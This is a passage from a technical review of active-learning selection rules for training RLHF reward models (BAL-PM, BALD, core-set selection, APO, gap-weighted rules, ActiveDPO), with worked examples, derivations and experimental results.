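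One can estimate the density of selected prompts around $x$ by counting the number $n$ inside a ball and dividing by the ball's volume. A ball of diameter $D$ in $d$ dimensions has a volume proportional to $D^d$, so the negative log density is $d \log D - \log n$, plus terms that are the same for every candidate. The estimator replaces $\log n$ with $\psi(n+1)$, which is close to $\log n$ for large $n$ and stays finite when $n = 0$. Dividing by $d$ gives the expression in the rule. The estimator comes from Kraskov and colleagues' 2004 method for measuring mutual information.

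Measuring distances across the whole pool of about 14,000 prompts distinguishes near from far much more finely than the simpler method of measuring them among the selected prompts only. After the first batch, at most 320 prompts have been selected, so the tenth-nearest selected neighbour of a question about tenancy law might be a question about divorce or cookery. The ball would then cover several unrelated topics, and the estimate would be a poor guide to whether the batch already contains tenancy questions.

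Using the whole pool also saves computation. Labelling a comparison moves it from the unlabelled set to the labelled set but leaves the combined set unchanged, so $D(x)$ stays the same while the pool and the language model are fixed. The BALD scores change only when the reward model is retrained. Within a batch, only the count $n(x)$ changes.

To fill a batch, the rule scores every unlabelled comparison and picks the highest-scoring one. It then adds one to the count of every prompt whose ball contains the new pick, lowers the scores of the comparisons on those prompts, and picks again. None of these steps requires a label. Each pick requires computing at most one distance per prompt. For a batch of 320, that is at most about 4.5 million distances, which takes seconds.

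When the pool contains repeated prompts, the number of neighbours $k$ must be larger than the number of repeats. Otherwise the $k$-th nearest neighbour of a prompt would be a copy of itself, $D$ would be zero and its logarithm would be undefined. This applies to the Reddit pool, which has six or seven comparisons per prompt, if it lists the prompt once for each comparison.

### The size of the penalty

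Compared with a prompt that has no selected neighbours, a prompt with $n$ of them loses

$$\frac{\beta}{d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Melo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and $d$ to 1. The first selected neighbour then adds a penalty of 0.01, the second adds 0.005, and ten together add about 0.029. Feature vectors from language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically have 4,096 entries, and setting $d$ to that number makes the penalty negligible.

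| Selected neighbours | Penalty with $d = 1$ | Penalty with $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.000002 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.000004 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.000006 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.000007 |

The $\log D$ part of the score doesn't depend on $d$. With $d$ at 4,096, the rule would still favour prompts in sparse parts of the pool, but the prompts already picked would have almost no effect on its choices. This probably explains why small values of $d$ worked better in practice, even though 4,096 is the correct number of dimensions.

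The next example uses $\beta = 0.01$ and $d = 1$. Prompts A and B have a $D$ of 1, prompt C has a $D$ of 2, and no two prompts are near each other. The last four columns show the scores before each pick, leaving out a constant of about 0.006 that all five comparisons share.

| Comparison | Prompt | BALD score | First pick | Second pick | Third pick | Fourth pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.120 | **0.120** | – | – | – |
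| 2 | A | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.108 | **0.108** |
| 3 | A | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 4 | B | 0.112 | 0.112 | **0.112** | – | – |
| 5 | C | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.110 | **0.110** | – |

BALD alone would choose the three comparisons on prompt A first. BAL-PM chooses one from each prompt and then returns to A. Comparison 5 gains $0.01 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.007, from its isolated position.

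The penalty works here because the BALD scores are close together. It has much less effect when the scores differ widely, partly because each further neighbour adds less to it than the one before, and partly because $n$ cannot exceed $k-1$, the number of prompts that can lie closer to $x$ than its $k$-th neighbour. With $k = 11$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty can never exceed 0.029. In the earlier example, 400 tenancy questions score 0.10 and everything else in the pool scores 0.01, a gap of 0.09. BAL-PM with $\beta = 0.01$ would fill the whole batch with tenancy questions, unless their balls were hundreds of times smaller than those of other prompts. With $\beta = 0.05$, three selected neighbours would be enough to close the gap. A suitable $\beta$ therefore depends on how much the BALD scores vary, and it may need adjusting for a different ensemble or dataset. BALD scores also tend to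 fall as labels accumulate, so a fixed $\beta$ gives the entropy term more influence later in a project.

The penalty is also only loosely related to how much less information a repeated label provides. When two ensemble members predict 0.72 and 0.28, labeling a second copy of the comparison provides 0.019 nats less information than labeling the first, and BAL-PM deducts 0.010. When they predict 0.9 and 0.1, the second label provides 0.22 nats less, but BAL-PM still deducts 0.010. The deduction is the right order of magnitude for noisy preference labels but would be far too small for reliable ones.

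### Results on Reddit posts and news articles

Melo and colleagues tested the rule on the 92,858 labelled comparisons from the Reddit summarisation data. For each selection rule, they selected 320 comparisons at a time, revealed the human labels and retrained the ensemble of heads before selecting the next batch. They repeated every run with five random seeds. They measured how well the reward models predicted people's preferences on held-out Reddit posts and on news articles, which none of the training comparisons covered.

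They also counted how many different prompts each batch contained. In a random batch of 320, about 99% of the prompts would be distinct. BALD's batches had only about 70%, so roughly 96 of the 320 comparisons repeated a prompt already in the batch. With BAL-PM, nearly all the prompts in a batch were distinct.

| Selection rule | Distinct prompts per batch | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
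| Random | about 99% (calculated) | baseline | baseline |
| BALD | about 70% | no better than random | better than random |
| BAL-PM | nearly all | 33% fewer labels than random | 68% fewer labels than random |

The results on the two test sets may differ because of the kind of comparison BALD selects. The ensemble disagrees most on unusual Reddit posts, and training on these could help the reward model more with unfamiliar material such as news than with typical Reddit posts. If so, the saving on news is evidence that uncertainty-based selection helps a reward model generalise, which matters because a language model in training soon produces responses unlike those in the preference data. However, the news set is small, with 2,284 comparisons against 50,719 in the Reddit test set, according to Gleave and Irving, who used the same data. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error from sampling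 alone is about 1.0 percentage points on news and 0.2 on Reddit.

A large percentage saving in labels can also correspond to a small difference in accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1%. If that rate holds here, using 33% fewer labels for the same result is equivalent to gaining about 0.6 percentage points at a fixed budget, and using 68% fewer is equivalent to gaining about 1.8 points. The financial saving could still be substantial. At Lambert's figure of roughly $500,000 for a smaller commercial contract, a third of the labels would cost about $165,000. In their NeurIPS presentation, Melo and colleagues estimate the potential saving at hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of labelling work.

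A reward model trained on 24,000 labels chosen by BAL-PM, about 26% of the pool, matched one trained on all 92,858. Selection accounts for only part of that reduction. If random selection needs about 1.5 times as many labels, as the 33% saving implies, about 36,000 random labels would also have matched the full set, and the other 57,000 would have added little under either method. The reward model, a small head on a frozen language model, may have reached the limit of what it could learn from the language model's features.

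Reaching 24,000 labels took 75 batches of 320, with retraining after each. A commercial contract with six weekly deliveries would need batches of 4,000 for the same total. The BALD scores would then become much more outdated within each batch. The entropy term would have to prevent more of the redundancy, and the experiments do not show whether it could.

BAL-PM also did better than the three rules that add randomness to the BALD scores. This result is less informative about SoftmaxBALD than about the other two, because SoftmaxBALD's default setting makes it close to random selection.

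Melo and colleagues then repeated the experiments using features from language models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, and BAL-PM kept its advantage. This is useful evidence because larger models have different feature spaces, and both parts of the rule depend on the features. The experiments don't show how the rule would perform if the language model were trained along with the head. The features would then change after every batch, and the distances would need to be recomputed.

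The ablations removed or replaced one part of the rule at a time. Without the entropy term, BAL-PM is BALD and loses the saving on Reddit. Without the BALD score, the rule spreads its picks over the prompts but does not account for the reward model's uncertainty about each comparison, and it also did worse than the full rule. Replacing the BALD score with total uncertainty worked poorly too. The gain therefore depends on both diversity and a reasonable estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

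### Redundant selection or poor estimates

The ablation of the entropy term is the best evidence that redundancy can ruin active selection for reward models. The ensemble, pool and batch size were the same with and without the term, so better uncertainty estimates can't explain the difference. BALD's scores contained enough information to reduce the number of labels needed on Reddit by a third, but choosing the examples with the highest scores didn't achieve that reduction.

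This comparison doesn't separate the entropy term's two effects. The term penalises prompts near earlier picks, and through $\log D$ it favours prompts in sparse parts of the pool, regardless of earlier picks. The gain could in principle come from the second effect, but the results for different values of $d$ make this less likely. Changing $d$ affects only the penalty for selected neighbours, so if the preference for sparse areas had produced the gain, a large $d$ should have worked about as well as a small one.

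*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) provides independent evidence from a similar setting. It uses Bayesian logistic regression on embeddings from large pretrained models, which is close to a linear reward head on a frozen language model. It describes the effect of filling a batch with the highest-scoring examples as "dramatic performance drops". The data did not consist of preferences, but the result supports the view that choosing examples by their individual scores can produce a bad batch.

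Repeated prompts alone don't fully explain why BALD only matched random selection on Reddit. Even if the reward model learned nothing from the 96 repeats in a batch, the other 224 labels would have beaten a random batch had each been worth more than about 1.4 times as much as a random label. So either BALD's picks were not that much better than random ones, or picks on different prompts also overlapped in what they taught the model. The proportion of distinct prompts doesn't measure that overlap. BAL-PM's penalty would still reduce it, because the balls extend beyond exact copies of a prompt.

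It is harder to tell whether redundancy also explains the failure that Gleave and Irving reported in 2022. Their rule chose from 16 random candidates at a time, so a region's share of the labeled examples could be at most about 16 times its share of the pool. The limit is about 290 times when BALD takes the top 320 of 92,858 candidates.

Gleave and Irving also selected their comparisons during the first pass of training, so later picks could use an ensemble that had already learned from earlier ones. This reduces redundancy further. They thought the selection rule was unlikely to be solely at fault, because a similar rule had worked for Christiano and colleagues on robotics tasks and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues chose from ten times as many candidates as they needed, so their selection could be similarly concentrated.

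The news results also point to poor estimates. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, BALD beat random selection on news articles despite its repetitive batches. Gleave and Irving tested their reward models on the same kind of news comparisons after 1,024 and 4,096 labels, and none of their rules significantly beat random selection. If redundancy were the main difference, Gleave and Irving should have had the better result, because their design allowed less of it. Perhaps about 20 heads on a large frozen language model give better estimates than a few fine-tuned copies of a small model. Neither team ran the other's ensemble, so this is a conjecture.

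The 2022 experiment may also have been too small to detect a realistic gain. When Gleave and Irving trained the same 417-million-parameter model on the full dataset with five random seeds, its accuracy on Reddit was 61.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.0 percentage points. On news the interval was ±5.0 points. BAL-PM's savings are roughly equivalent to an improvement of 0.6 points on Reddit or 1.8 on news. If runs with selected labels varied as much as those on the full dataset, improvements of that size would have been too small to detect, so "no significant difference" is compatible with a rule that works about as well as BAL-PM.

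In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) showed that disagreement within an ensemble can identify useful prompts even without a diversity term. They trained language models online, generating 20 responses to each prompt. Each ensemble member voted for one response, and the entropy of the votes measured how much the members disagreed. Prompts with disagreement above an automatic threshold went to the labeller, and the ensemble labelled the rest. The control differed only in sending the same proportion of prompts to the labeller at random. Over three seeds, selection by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than random selection at every labelling budget the two versions shared.

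This method has little opportunity to select redundant prompts. In the runs with the control, it sent about 43% of each random batch to the labeller, so any type of prompt's share of the labels could be at most about 2.3 times its share of the batch.

| Selection method | Share of candidates selected | Greatest possible over-representation |
|---|---|---|
| BALD, first batch | 320 of 92,858 | about 290 times |
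| Gleave and Irving's rule | 1 of 16 | about 16 times |
| AERO | about 43% | about 2.3 times |

The result fits the view that scoring examples separately is safe when the design keeps the selected examples from clustering. However, the labeller in Singhal and colleagues' experiments was a reward model that always labelled the same comparison the same way. Human labels are much noisier, and noise makes epistemic uncertainty harder both to estimate and to benefit from.

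Better estimates would not guarantee a gain either. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested a selection rule based on exactly how much worse the model's prediction on each example is than the best possible prediction. With one training label per image, this rule gave lower accuracy over the whole labelling run than random selection on four of five image datasets, although its final accuracy was higher on four of the five. On APPA-REAL, where models estimate people's ages from photographs, the rule beat random selection for all 14 methods of estimating uncertainty, but for ten of them, selecting by the method's own estimates worked better than the rule.

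These results come from image tasks, so they can't settle the dispute about reward models, but they do weaken the inference from Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36 between estimated uncertainty and error. Perfect estimates of error are neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing examples well, because the error on an example doesn't measure how much its label would improve the model on other examples.

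Another possible fault, according to Zhao and Jun (2026) in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, is that many rules use only the width of the confidence interval around a reward gap and ignore its position. If the aim is to predict which response people prefer, a wide interval entirely above zero matters less than a narrow one that includes zero. Suppose one reward gap has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Two standard deviations on either side give intervals of 1 to 5 and −0.8 to 1.2. A rule based on width picks the first comparison, although the reward model can already predict the winner with confidence.

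This criticism applies less to BALD. It scores the two comparisons at about 0.023 and 0.031 nats, so it would choose the one whose winner is in doubt. Gleave and Irving's rule used the variance of the choice probability, which also falls as the winner becomes clear. Position therefore probably doesn't explain either rule's failures, but it could affect designs that minimise uncertainty about the reward in general.

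The evidence supports redundancy as the main reason BALD failed on Reddit in the 2024 experiments. For the 2022 study, poor estimates and low statistical power are at least as plausible as redundancy. Testing both ensembles with both selection procedures, on the same pool and with more seeds, could distinguish between these explanations.

### Later use and replication

No independent team appears to have rerun BAL-PM, though researchers have cited it and borrowed parts of its design. *ActiveUltraFeedback* cites it, among other papers, for an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model. Singhal and colleagues discuss BAL-PM as related work but compare their method with three online training methods instead. Shen and colleagues' benchmark of eight rules includes BatchBALD, the entropy of a single prediction and several classical designs, but not BAL-PM.

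*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when training language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, but it didn't test BAL-PM's claim either. Its only active rule chose prompts by entropy and then filtered response pairs by the difference between their rewards. The paper attributes the result to the variety of newly generated responses and to how much the language models already knew. Those conditions would also leave less for BAL-PM to gain, since a rule can't save many labels if most candidates are about equally useful.

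BAL-PM's reported savings come from one team's experiments with one pool of summaries. Five seeds and three sizes of language model make a chance result less likely, but they don't show that the savings extend to chat, programming or other tasks. The pool also has six or seven comparisons per prompt, which makes it an unusually favourable test for a rule that avoids repeated prompts. Testing on a pool with one comparison per prompt would show whether the penalty helps when the overlap comes only from similar prompts.

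### Limits of relying on prompt features

Melo and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its dependence on the language model's feature space. The entropy term uses distance in that space to measure how different two prompts are. Like the overlap measures discussed earlier, it treats two different kinds of request as repeats if the feature space doesn't distinguish them. If the features separate languages strongly, the rule may treat the same question in English and Finnish as two unrelated prompts and query both.

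Nonsense prompts are a related weakness. Strings of random characters don't resemble one another, so a feature space may scatter them far from everything else. Each would then have a large $D$ and few selected neighbours, so it would look novel however many other nonsense prompts the rule had already chosen. With $\beta = 0.01$, a prompt with a $D$ ten times the usual size gains 0.023, almost as much as an ordinary prompt would lose by having ten selected neighbours. The ensemble may also disagree about responses to nonsense prompts, which would raise their scores further. The Reddit pool had already been through quality control, so the experiments don't show how serious this problem would be with prompts taken directly from users. Filtering the pool before selection would remove the obvious cases.

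The entropy term also doesn't depend on the responses. Two comparisons on one prompt get the same penalty whether their responses are nearly identical or differ in ways absent from the reward model's training data. A comparison between two wrong answers to a mathematics question may provide little information about a comparison between a correct answer and a polite refusal, but choosing the first makes BAL-PM less likely to choose the second. The BALD score does depend on the responses, so BAL-PM can still choose the second comparison if its score is high enough.

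Melo and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a language model, so they measured savings in predicting preferences, not in producing better responses. The two can differ because training pushes a language model towards responses that score highly, and a small error on those responses can matter more than many errors on ordinary summaries. Spreading labels across the prompts in the pool doesn't ensure that the labels cover those responses, or that the pool resembles the prompts people will give the model.

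## Choosing the feature space and checking what the labels cover

BAL-PM treats two comparisons as similar when their prompts are similar. But a reward model can learn the same thing from comparisons on very different prompts, or unrelated things from two comparisons on one prompt. How diverse a batch looks therefore depends on the feature space in which the selection rule measures distance. The rule can use prompt embeddings (the vectors a language model assigns to prompts), the difference between the two responses' features, or gradients, which describe how a label would change the reward model's weights.

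### Three comparisons in three spaces

Suppose a reward model's features record only the accuracy and the length of a response, and the pool contains three comparisons:

- Comparison A pairs a correct and an incorrect answer of equal length to a question about tenancy law.
- Comparison B pairs a long and a short answer to the same question, both correct.
- Comparison C pairs a long and a short answer to a question about cookery, both correct.

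A and B share a prompt, so their prompt embeddings are identical. But their feature differences, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, so for a linear head with independent prior weights, a label on A provides no information about B. The prompts of B and C are far apart, but both pairs have the feature difference (0, 1), so C duplicates B for a linear head.

If training also changes the layers below the head, B and C overlap less when compared by their gradients. People who like long legal answers may prefer short recipes, and a network with adjustable features could learn that. Suppose the network computes its length feature as $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the length of a legal answer and $x_2$ the length of a cookery answer (whichever doesn't apply is zero). The head multiplies this feature by $v$. All three weights are 1, and each long answer is one unit longer than the short one.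 The gradient of the reward gap with respect to $(v, a_1, a_2)$ is then (1, 1, 0) for B and (1, 0, 1) for C. The cosine between these vectors is 0.5, so the two labels overlap only partly. If separate weights compute accuracy, A's gradient stays at right angles to both.

| Pair | Prompt embeddings | Feature differences | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Identical | At right angles | At right angles |
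| B and C | Far apart | Identical | Cosine of 0.5 |

Feature differences are the right measure for a linear head on a frozen language model, because the head's predictions depend only on these differences. Gradients suit a reward model whose layers all change during training, but they take more compute and are accurate only for small changes in the weights. Prompt embeddings match neither case exactly, but a developer can use them before generating any responses.

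### Core-set selection and outliers

Some selection rules ignore the reward model's uncertainty and try to leave no part of the pool far from a labelled example. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) proposed core-set selection, which aims to minimise the covering radius, the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest labelled example. This is the k-centre problem. Finding the best set is too hard for large pools, so a greedy version repeatedly labels the example whose nearest labelled example is farthest away.

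The greedy radius is at most twice the best possible. Suppose the greedy radius is $r$ after $b$ picks, so some example is at least $r$ from every labelled one. That example and the $b$ picks are all at least $r$ from each other and from anything labelled earlier. If a different set of $b$ picks had a radius below $r/2$, it would have to cover these $b+1$ examples, so two of them would share a pick and lie less than $r$ apart, which is a contradiction.

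Sener and Savarese also prove that the covering radius bounds the average loss over the pool, up to a term that shrinks as the pool grows. Their proof assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the input and that the model fits every training label perfectly. Preference data violate the second assumption, since a reward model could fit every label only by memorising the noise. The bound also doesn't improve when a new label leaves the radius unchanged, even though a second noisy label on the same comparison can be almost as useful as the first.

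On three image classification tasks, core-set selection beat random selection and several uncertainty rules. One of these rules used the hidden labels to favour the images with the highest actual loss, yet it did worse than random selection. When Sener and Savarese plotted 1,000 images it had selected, large parts of the feature space were empty, and they attribute the poor result to this clustering.

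Core-set selection picks the farthest example, which may be far away because it is useless. Suppose 1,000 ordinary comparisons all lie within a distance of 2 of one another, while 20 garbled ones lie at least 5 from everything else. Starting from one ordinary label, the greedy rule selects all 20 garbled comparisons before another ordinary one. Sener and Savarese's robust version allows up to 0.01% of the unlabelled examples to remain uncovered, which would be at most nine comparisons in Melo and colleagues' pool of 92,858.

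Outliers can be far more common than that. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight selection rules, including BALD and three forms of core-set selection, on questions about images, using five models and four datasets. The rules did little or no better than random selection. To find out why, the team trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in each correct answer. For 25% to 30% of the examples, confidence stayed low throughout training. All the examples in a random sample the team inspected from this group fell into a few recognisable types, such as questions that require reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it.

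Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers, because their members resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data. The selection rules picked them early and in large numbers. Uncertainty rules did so because the model's uncertainty about them stayed high. Core-set selection did so because they looked different from the labelled examples, and they still looked different in the next round because the model never learned to represent them well.

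When the team removed the hardest-to-learn half of the pool, active selection needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing 25% helped less, and removing 10% helped least. Only 25% to 30% of the pool had persistently low confidence, so some of the gain from removing half may come from removing other examples. The procedure also used every label in the pool, so it can be used only to diagnose the problem, not to prevent it.

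Preference pools probably contain similar groups. If people choose between two long programs by running them, and the reward model's features don't record whether a program runs, more labels on such comparisons won't help, though the ensemble may keep disagreeing about them. A developer could watch for types of comparison that the model still predicts poorly after many labels, and stop buying those labels until the features improve.

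### Measuring coverage with the largest remaining variance

The covering radius treats every direction in feature space alike. With a linear head, a better measure is available, because the matrix $H$ records how much the prior and the labels constrain the reward in each direction. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of feature differences on which the reward model needs to be accurate. The largest remaining variance of a reward gap in that set is

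$$\max_{u \in \mathcal{T}}\; u^\top H^{-1} u$$

and a lower value means better coverage. (Papers often write $V$ for this matrix, especially when they set all the label weights to 1.) Statisticians call the choice of labels that minimises this maximum G-optimal design. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimal design, the log-determinant rule, partly because it doesn't require anyone to specify $\mathcal{T}$.

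Suppose there are two directions at right angles, each with a prior precision of 1. A project can collect 100 labels on feature differences of length 1, and every prediction is near 0.5, so each label adds 0.25 to the precision in its own direction. If all the labels go to the first direction, its precision rises to 26 and its standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{26}$, or 0.20. The second direction's standard deviation stays at 1.00.

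| Labels in each direction | Standard deviation, first direction | Standard deviation, second direction | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Moving ten labels nearly halves the uncertainty in the neglected direction and barely increases it in the other. An ordinary accuracy test could still favour the first row. If the held-out comparisons differ mainly in the first direction, as the labelled ones do, the reward model with the worst coverage will score highest.

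The gap becomes more serious when developers train a language model (the policy) against the reward model. Suppose people don't care about the second feature, but the reward model's weight on it is off by one standard deviation. With no labels in that direction, the error is 1.00, and the policy can gain 3 points of reward by shifting the feature three units, without improving its responses. With 50 labels there, the same shift would gain only 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues give this kind of exploitation as a reason for the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. The penalty limits how far the policy can move but doesn't correct the error in the weight.

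A linear head with a zero-mean prior avoids the simplest version of this problem because it gives an unlabelled feature zero weight if that feature is independent of the labelled ones. Zero can still be the wrong weight, as the next example shows.

### What choosing the largest variance guarantees

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which random selection fails. There are $N$ prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0) on every prompt except one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are $(0.5\alpha, 0.87\alpha)$, so the better response scores $\alpha/2$ higher on every prompt. A small random sample will probably miss the unusual prompt. If it does, and every label in the sample favours the better response, the best-fitting weights of length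 $\alpha$ or less are $(\alpha, 0)$. With these weights, the better response to the unusual prompt scores $\alpha/2$ lower than the worse one, so the policy chooses the worse response.

A rule that labels the comparison with the largest variance would pick the unusual prompt second. But the example is a limited argument against random selection. With 10,001 prompts and 100 labels, random selection fails in this way about 98% of the time, but only because the construction sets $\alpha$ to 18.4, so labellers choose the better response 99.99% of the time. The reward lost is 9.2 on one prompt, or about 0.0009 averaged over all of them. Das and colleagues count this as a large failure because they measure the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt, where the shortfall is the true reward of the best available response minus that of the response the policy chooses.

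Their algorithm, active preference optimisation (APO), finds the prompt and pair of responses with the largest $u^\top H^{-1}u$, requests one label, refits the reward model and repeats. After $T$ labels, its shortfall is at most of the order of

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}$$

ignoring logarithms, constants and a factor for the size of the true weights. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/w$ for any comparison. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels.

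The proof relies on the policy choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. That response can be worse than the best one only if the estimated gap between their rewards is wrong by at least the shortfall. This error is at most the gap's standard deviation multiplied by a term for how far the estimated weights are from the true ones. APO always labels the comparison with the largest standard deviation, so this gap can't be more uncertain than the one just labelled. The uncertainty of the labelled comparisons must eventually fall, because each label shrinks the variance in its own direction and there are only $d$ independent directions.

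The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known, fixed features, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that features and weights have bounded length. Das and colleagues extend the analysis to more general reward models in an appendix. The bound is also loose. The constant $\kappa$ is at least 4, and about 22 if some reward gaps reach 3. With 4,096 features and $\kappa = 4$, the expression above falls below 1 only after 67 million labels. So the theorem supports seeking out the largest variance, but gives no usable estimate of how many labels a project needs.

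The experiments also use a different selection rule from the one in the theorem. To save computation, the practical version of APO calculates all the variances at the start of a batch, selects the comparisons with the highest variances, and updates the matrix only afterwards. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut, which scores each comparison separately and so fills batches with near-copies.

APO still did well on film reviews labelled by a sentiment classifier. A GPT-2 reward model trained on the 5% that APO selected from a pool of 5,000 comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with APO's 10% beat one trained with the random 40% in 60% of cases. On Anthropic's dialogue data, APO also won 60% of the time when both methods had 2,000 labels. But for that test the team built a pool in which 56% of comparisons were near-ties, up from 43% in the source data,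 and they note that random selection is more likely to do badly on such a pool. Easier labels in the first test and a pool built to favour careful selection in the second may explain part of APO's advantage.

### Precision in proportion to the gap

Zhao and Jun set a different goal, which is to predict the preferred response correctly on every comparison in the pool. A large reward gap then tolerates a large error, and a small gap needs a precise estimate. Their measure of difficulty divides the remaining variance by the square of the true gap:

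$$\rho^* = \min_{q}\,\max_{u}\; \frac{u^\top H_q^{-1} u}{(u^\top \theta^*)^2}$$

Here $\theta^*$ contains the true weights, $q$ is the share of labels that goes to each comparison, and $H_q$ is the average information per label under those shares. If two comparisons have gaps of 1 and 0.1, the second needs a variance 100 times smaller.

Zhao and Jun prove that their algorithm needs a number of labels roughly proportional to $\rho^*$, plus terms that don't depend on it. This guarantee is instance-dependent, meaning it improves when the pool is easy, while APO's allows for the worst case. They also prove that no method that works on every such problem can do much better than $\rho^*$. If no gap exceeds 3, their two results differ by a factor of about 2.8, ignoring logarithms and fixed constants.

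They illustrate the benefit with $d$ comparisons at right angles, where one has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based on variance alone spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to resolve the hard comparison. A rule that stops labelling the easy comparisons once their answers are clear needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the second needs 200, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

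The assumptions are stricter than APO's in some ways. There must be no exact ties, the algorithm needs to know in advance how close to certain the labels can be, and people must label some comparisons repeatedly and independently. At the end, the algorithm collects new labels for everything it selected, because the statistical guarantee doesn't hold for labels that influenced later choices. With 4,096 features, the warm-up stage alone would take more than 20 billion labels. Even for the paper's synthetic test, with 100 comparisons and 15 features, the formula calls for more than three million. Zhao and Jun used 75, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

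Their simpler greedy rule needs no warm-up. It picks the comparison with the largest value of $D(u) - |\hat g(u)|$, where $D$ is half the width of the confidence interval and $\hat g$ is the estimated reward gap. Of the two intervals compared earlier, the one from 1 to 5 scores $2 - 3 = -1$ and the one from −0.8 to 1.2 scores $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a linear head on Gemma 2 and batches of 50, training on the rule's selections gave more accurate preference predictions over 50 runs than random selection, APO, D-optimal design and two other rules did. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved slowly, while choosing the smallest estimated gaps did poorly at first but improved faster later.

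Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. The greedy rule's choices did better on average than those of all five alternatives when judged by two larger reward models. Some confidence intervals included zero, and the gains over D-optimal design were among the smaller ones.

The synthetic test shows that always labelling the closest comparison can leave coverage poor. Of the 100 comparisons, 40 had small gaps and differed from the true weight vector in a single shared direction. A rule that always chose the smallest estimated gap kept choosing those 40, so the other directions received few labels. Many easy comparisons remained uncertain even after 20,000 labels.

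Whether near-ties need this much precision depends on how the reward model will be used. Determining which response is better takes 10,000 times as many labels when the true gap is 0.01 as when it is 1, yet a policy that picks the wrong response at the smaller gap loses only 0.01 of reward. Das and colleagues' shortfall measure reflects how small this loss is. Zhao and Jun object that the measure considers only the best response to each prompt, so a reward model could rank all the others wrongly and still have no shortfall. Those rankings matter in reinforcement learning because the policy learns from the scores of all the responses it produces, including mediocre ones. Zhao and Jun leave open how accuracy on comparisons affects the final language model.

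### Spread, moderate gaps and the model's own gradients

Shen and colleagues' D-optimal rule favours comparisons that have widely spread feature differences and no obvious winner. They liken a comparison with an obvious winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Their benchmark also tests the two criteria separately. One rule maximises the spread of the feature differences and ignores the predictions, and another picks the comparisons with predictions nearest 0.5 and ignores the features. Both did worse than the D-optimal rule.

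The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with ten responses to each of 40,000 training prompts. In each round, each rule selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons from about 20,000 candidates on 500 random prompts. An existing reward model supplied the labels. The team then measured how well the new reward model ranked responses and how good its top choice was, using 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses each. The two versions of D-optimal design performed best and varied least across five seeds. Both improved with smaller batches, which fits the redundancy account, but the other rules showed no clear trend.

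Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts usually made learning more efficient, and it helped the nearest-to-0.5 rule most. One likely reason is that cross-prompt labels also constrain the prompt features that cancel in same-prompt comparisons. A reward model can easily label cross-prompt pairs, but a person may struggle to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good legal answer.

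Shen and colleagues' rule depends on the features in the reward model's last layer. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the gradients of the language model being trained. Each comparison's feature vector is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' DPO rewards. The rule picks the comparison with the largest variance and, like the greedy log-determinant rule, updates the matrix after every pick within a batch.

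Full gradients would be as large as the model itself, so the team computes gradients only for the LoRA weights and compresses each one to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. A random projection approximately preserves the angles between vectors, and at this size the typical error in a cosine is about 0.01. Performance was worse with fewer dimensions and no better with more.

The magnitude of the gradients creates another bias. Lin and colleagues rescale every gradient to magnitude 1, because otherwise the rule would select responses partly by their length. The paper says in one place that the rule would favour short responses and in another that it would favour long ones. Rescaling improved results on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, but made little difference on Reddit summaries, which vary less in length.

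In each round, ActiveDPO selected 50 of 3,000 comparisons, made from three new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Across Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, models trained on ActiveDPO's selections generally earned higher rewards than those trained on random selections, APO's selections or those of an earlier heuristic. With Llama-2-7B on Reddit, all the methods earned similar rewards. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the final responses, so the test can't distinguish better responses from responses that exploit that model's errors. The comparison with APO is also uneven, because APO used the original responses while ActiveDPO generated new ones every round.

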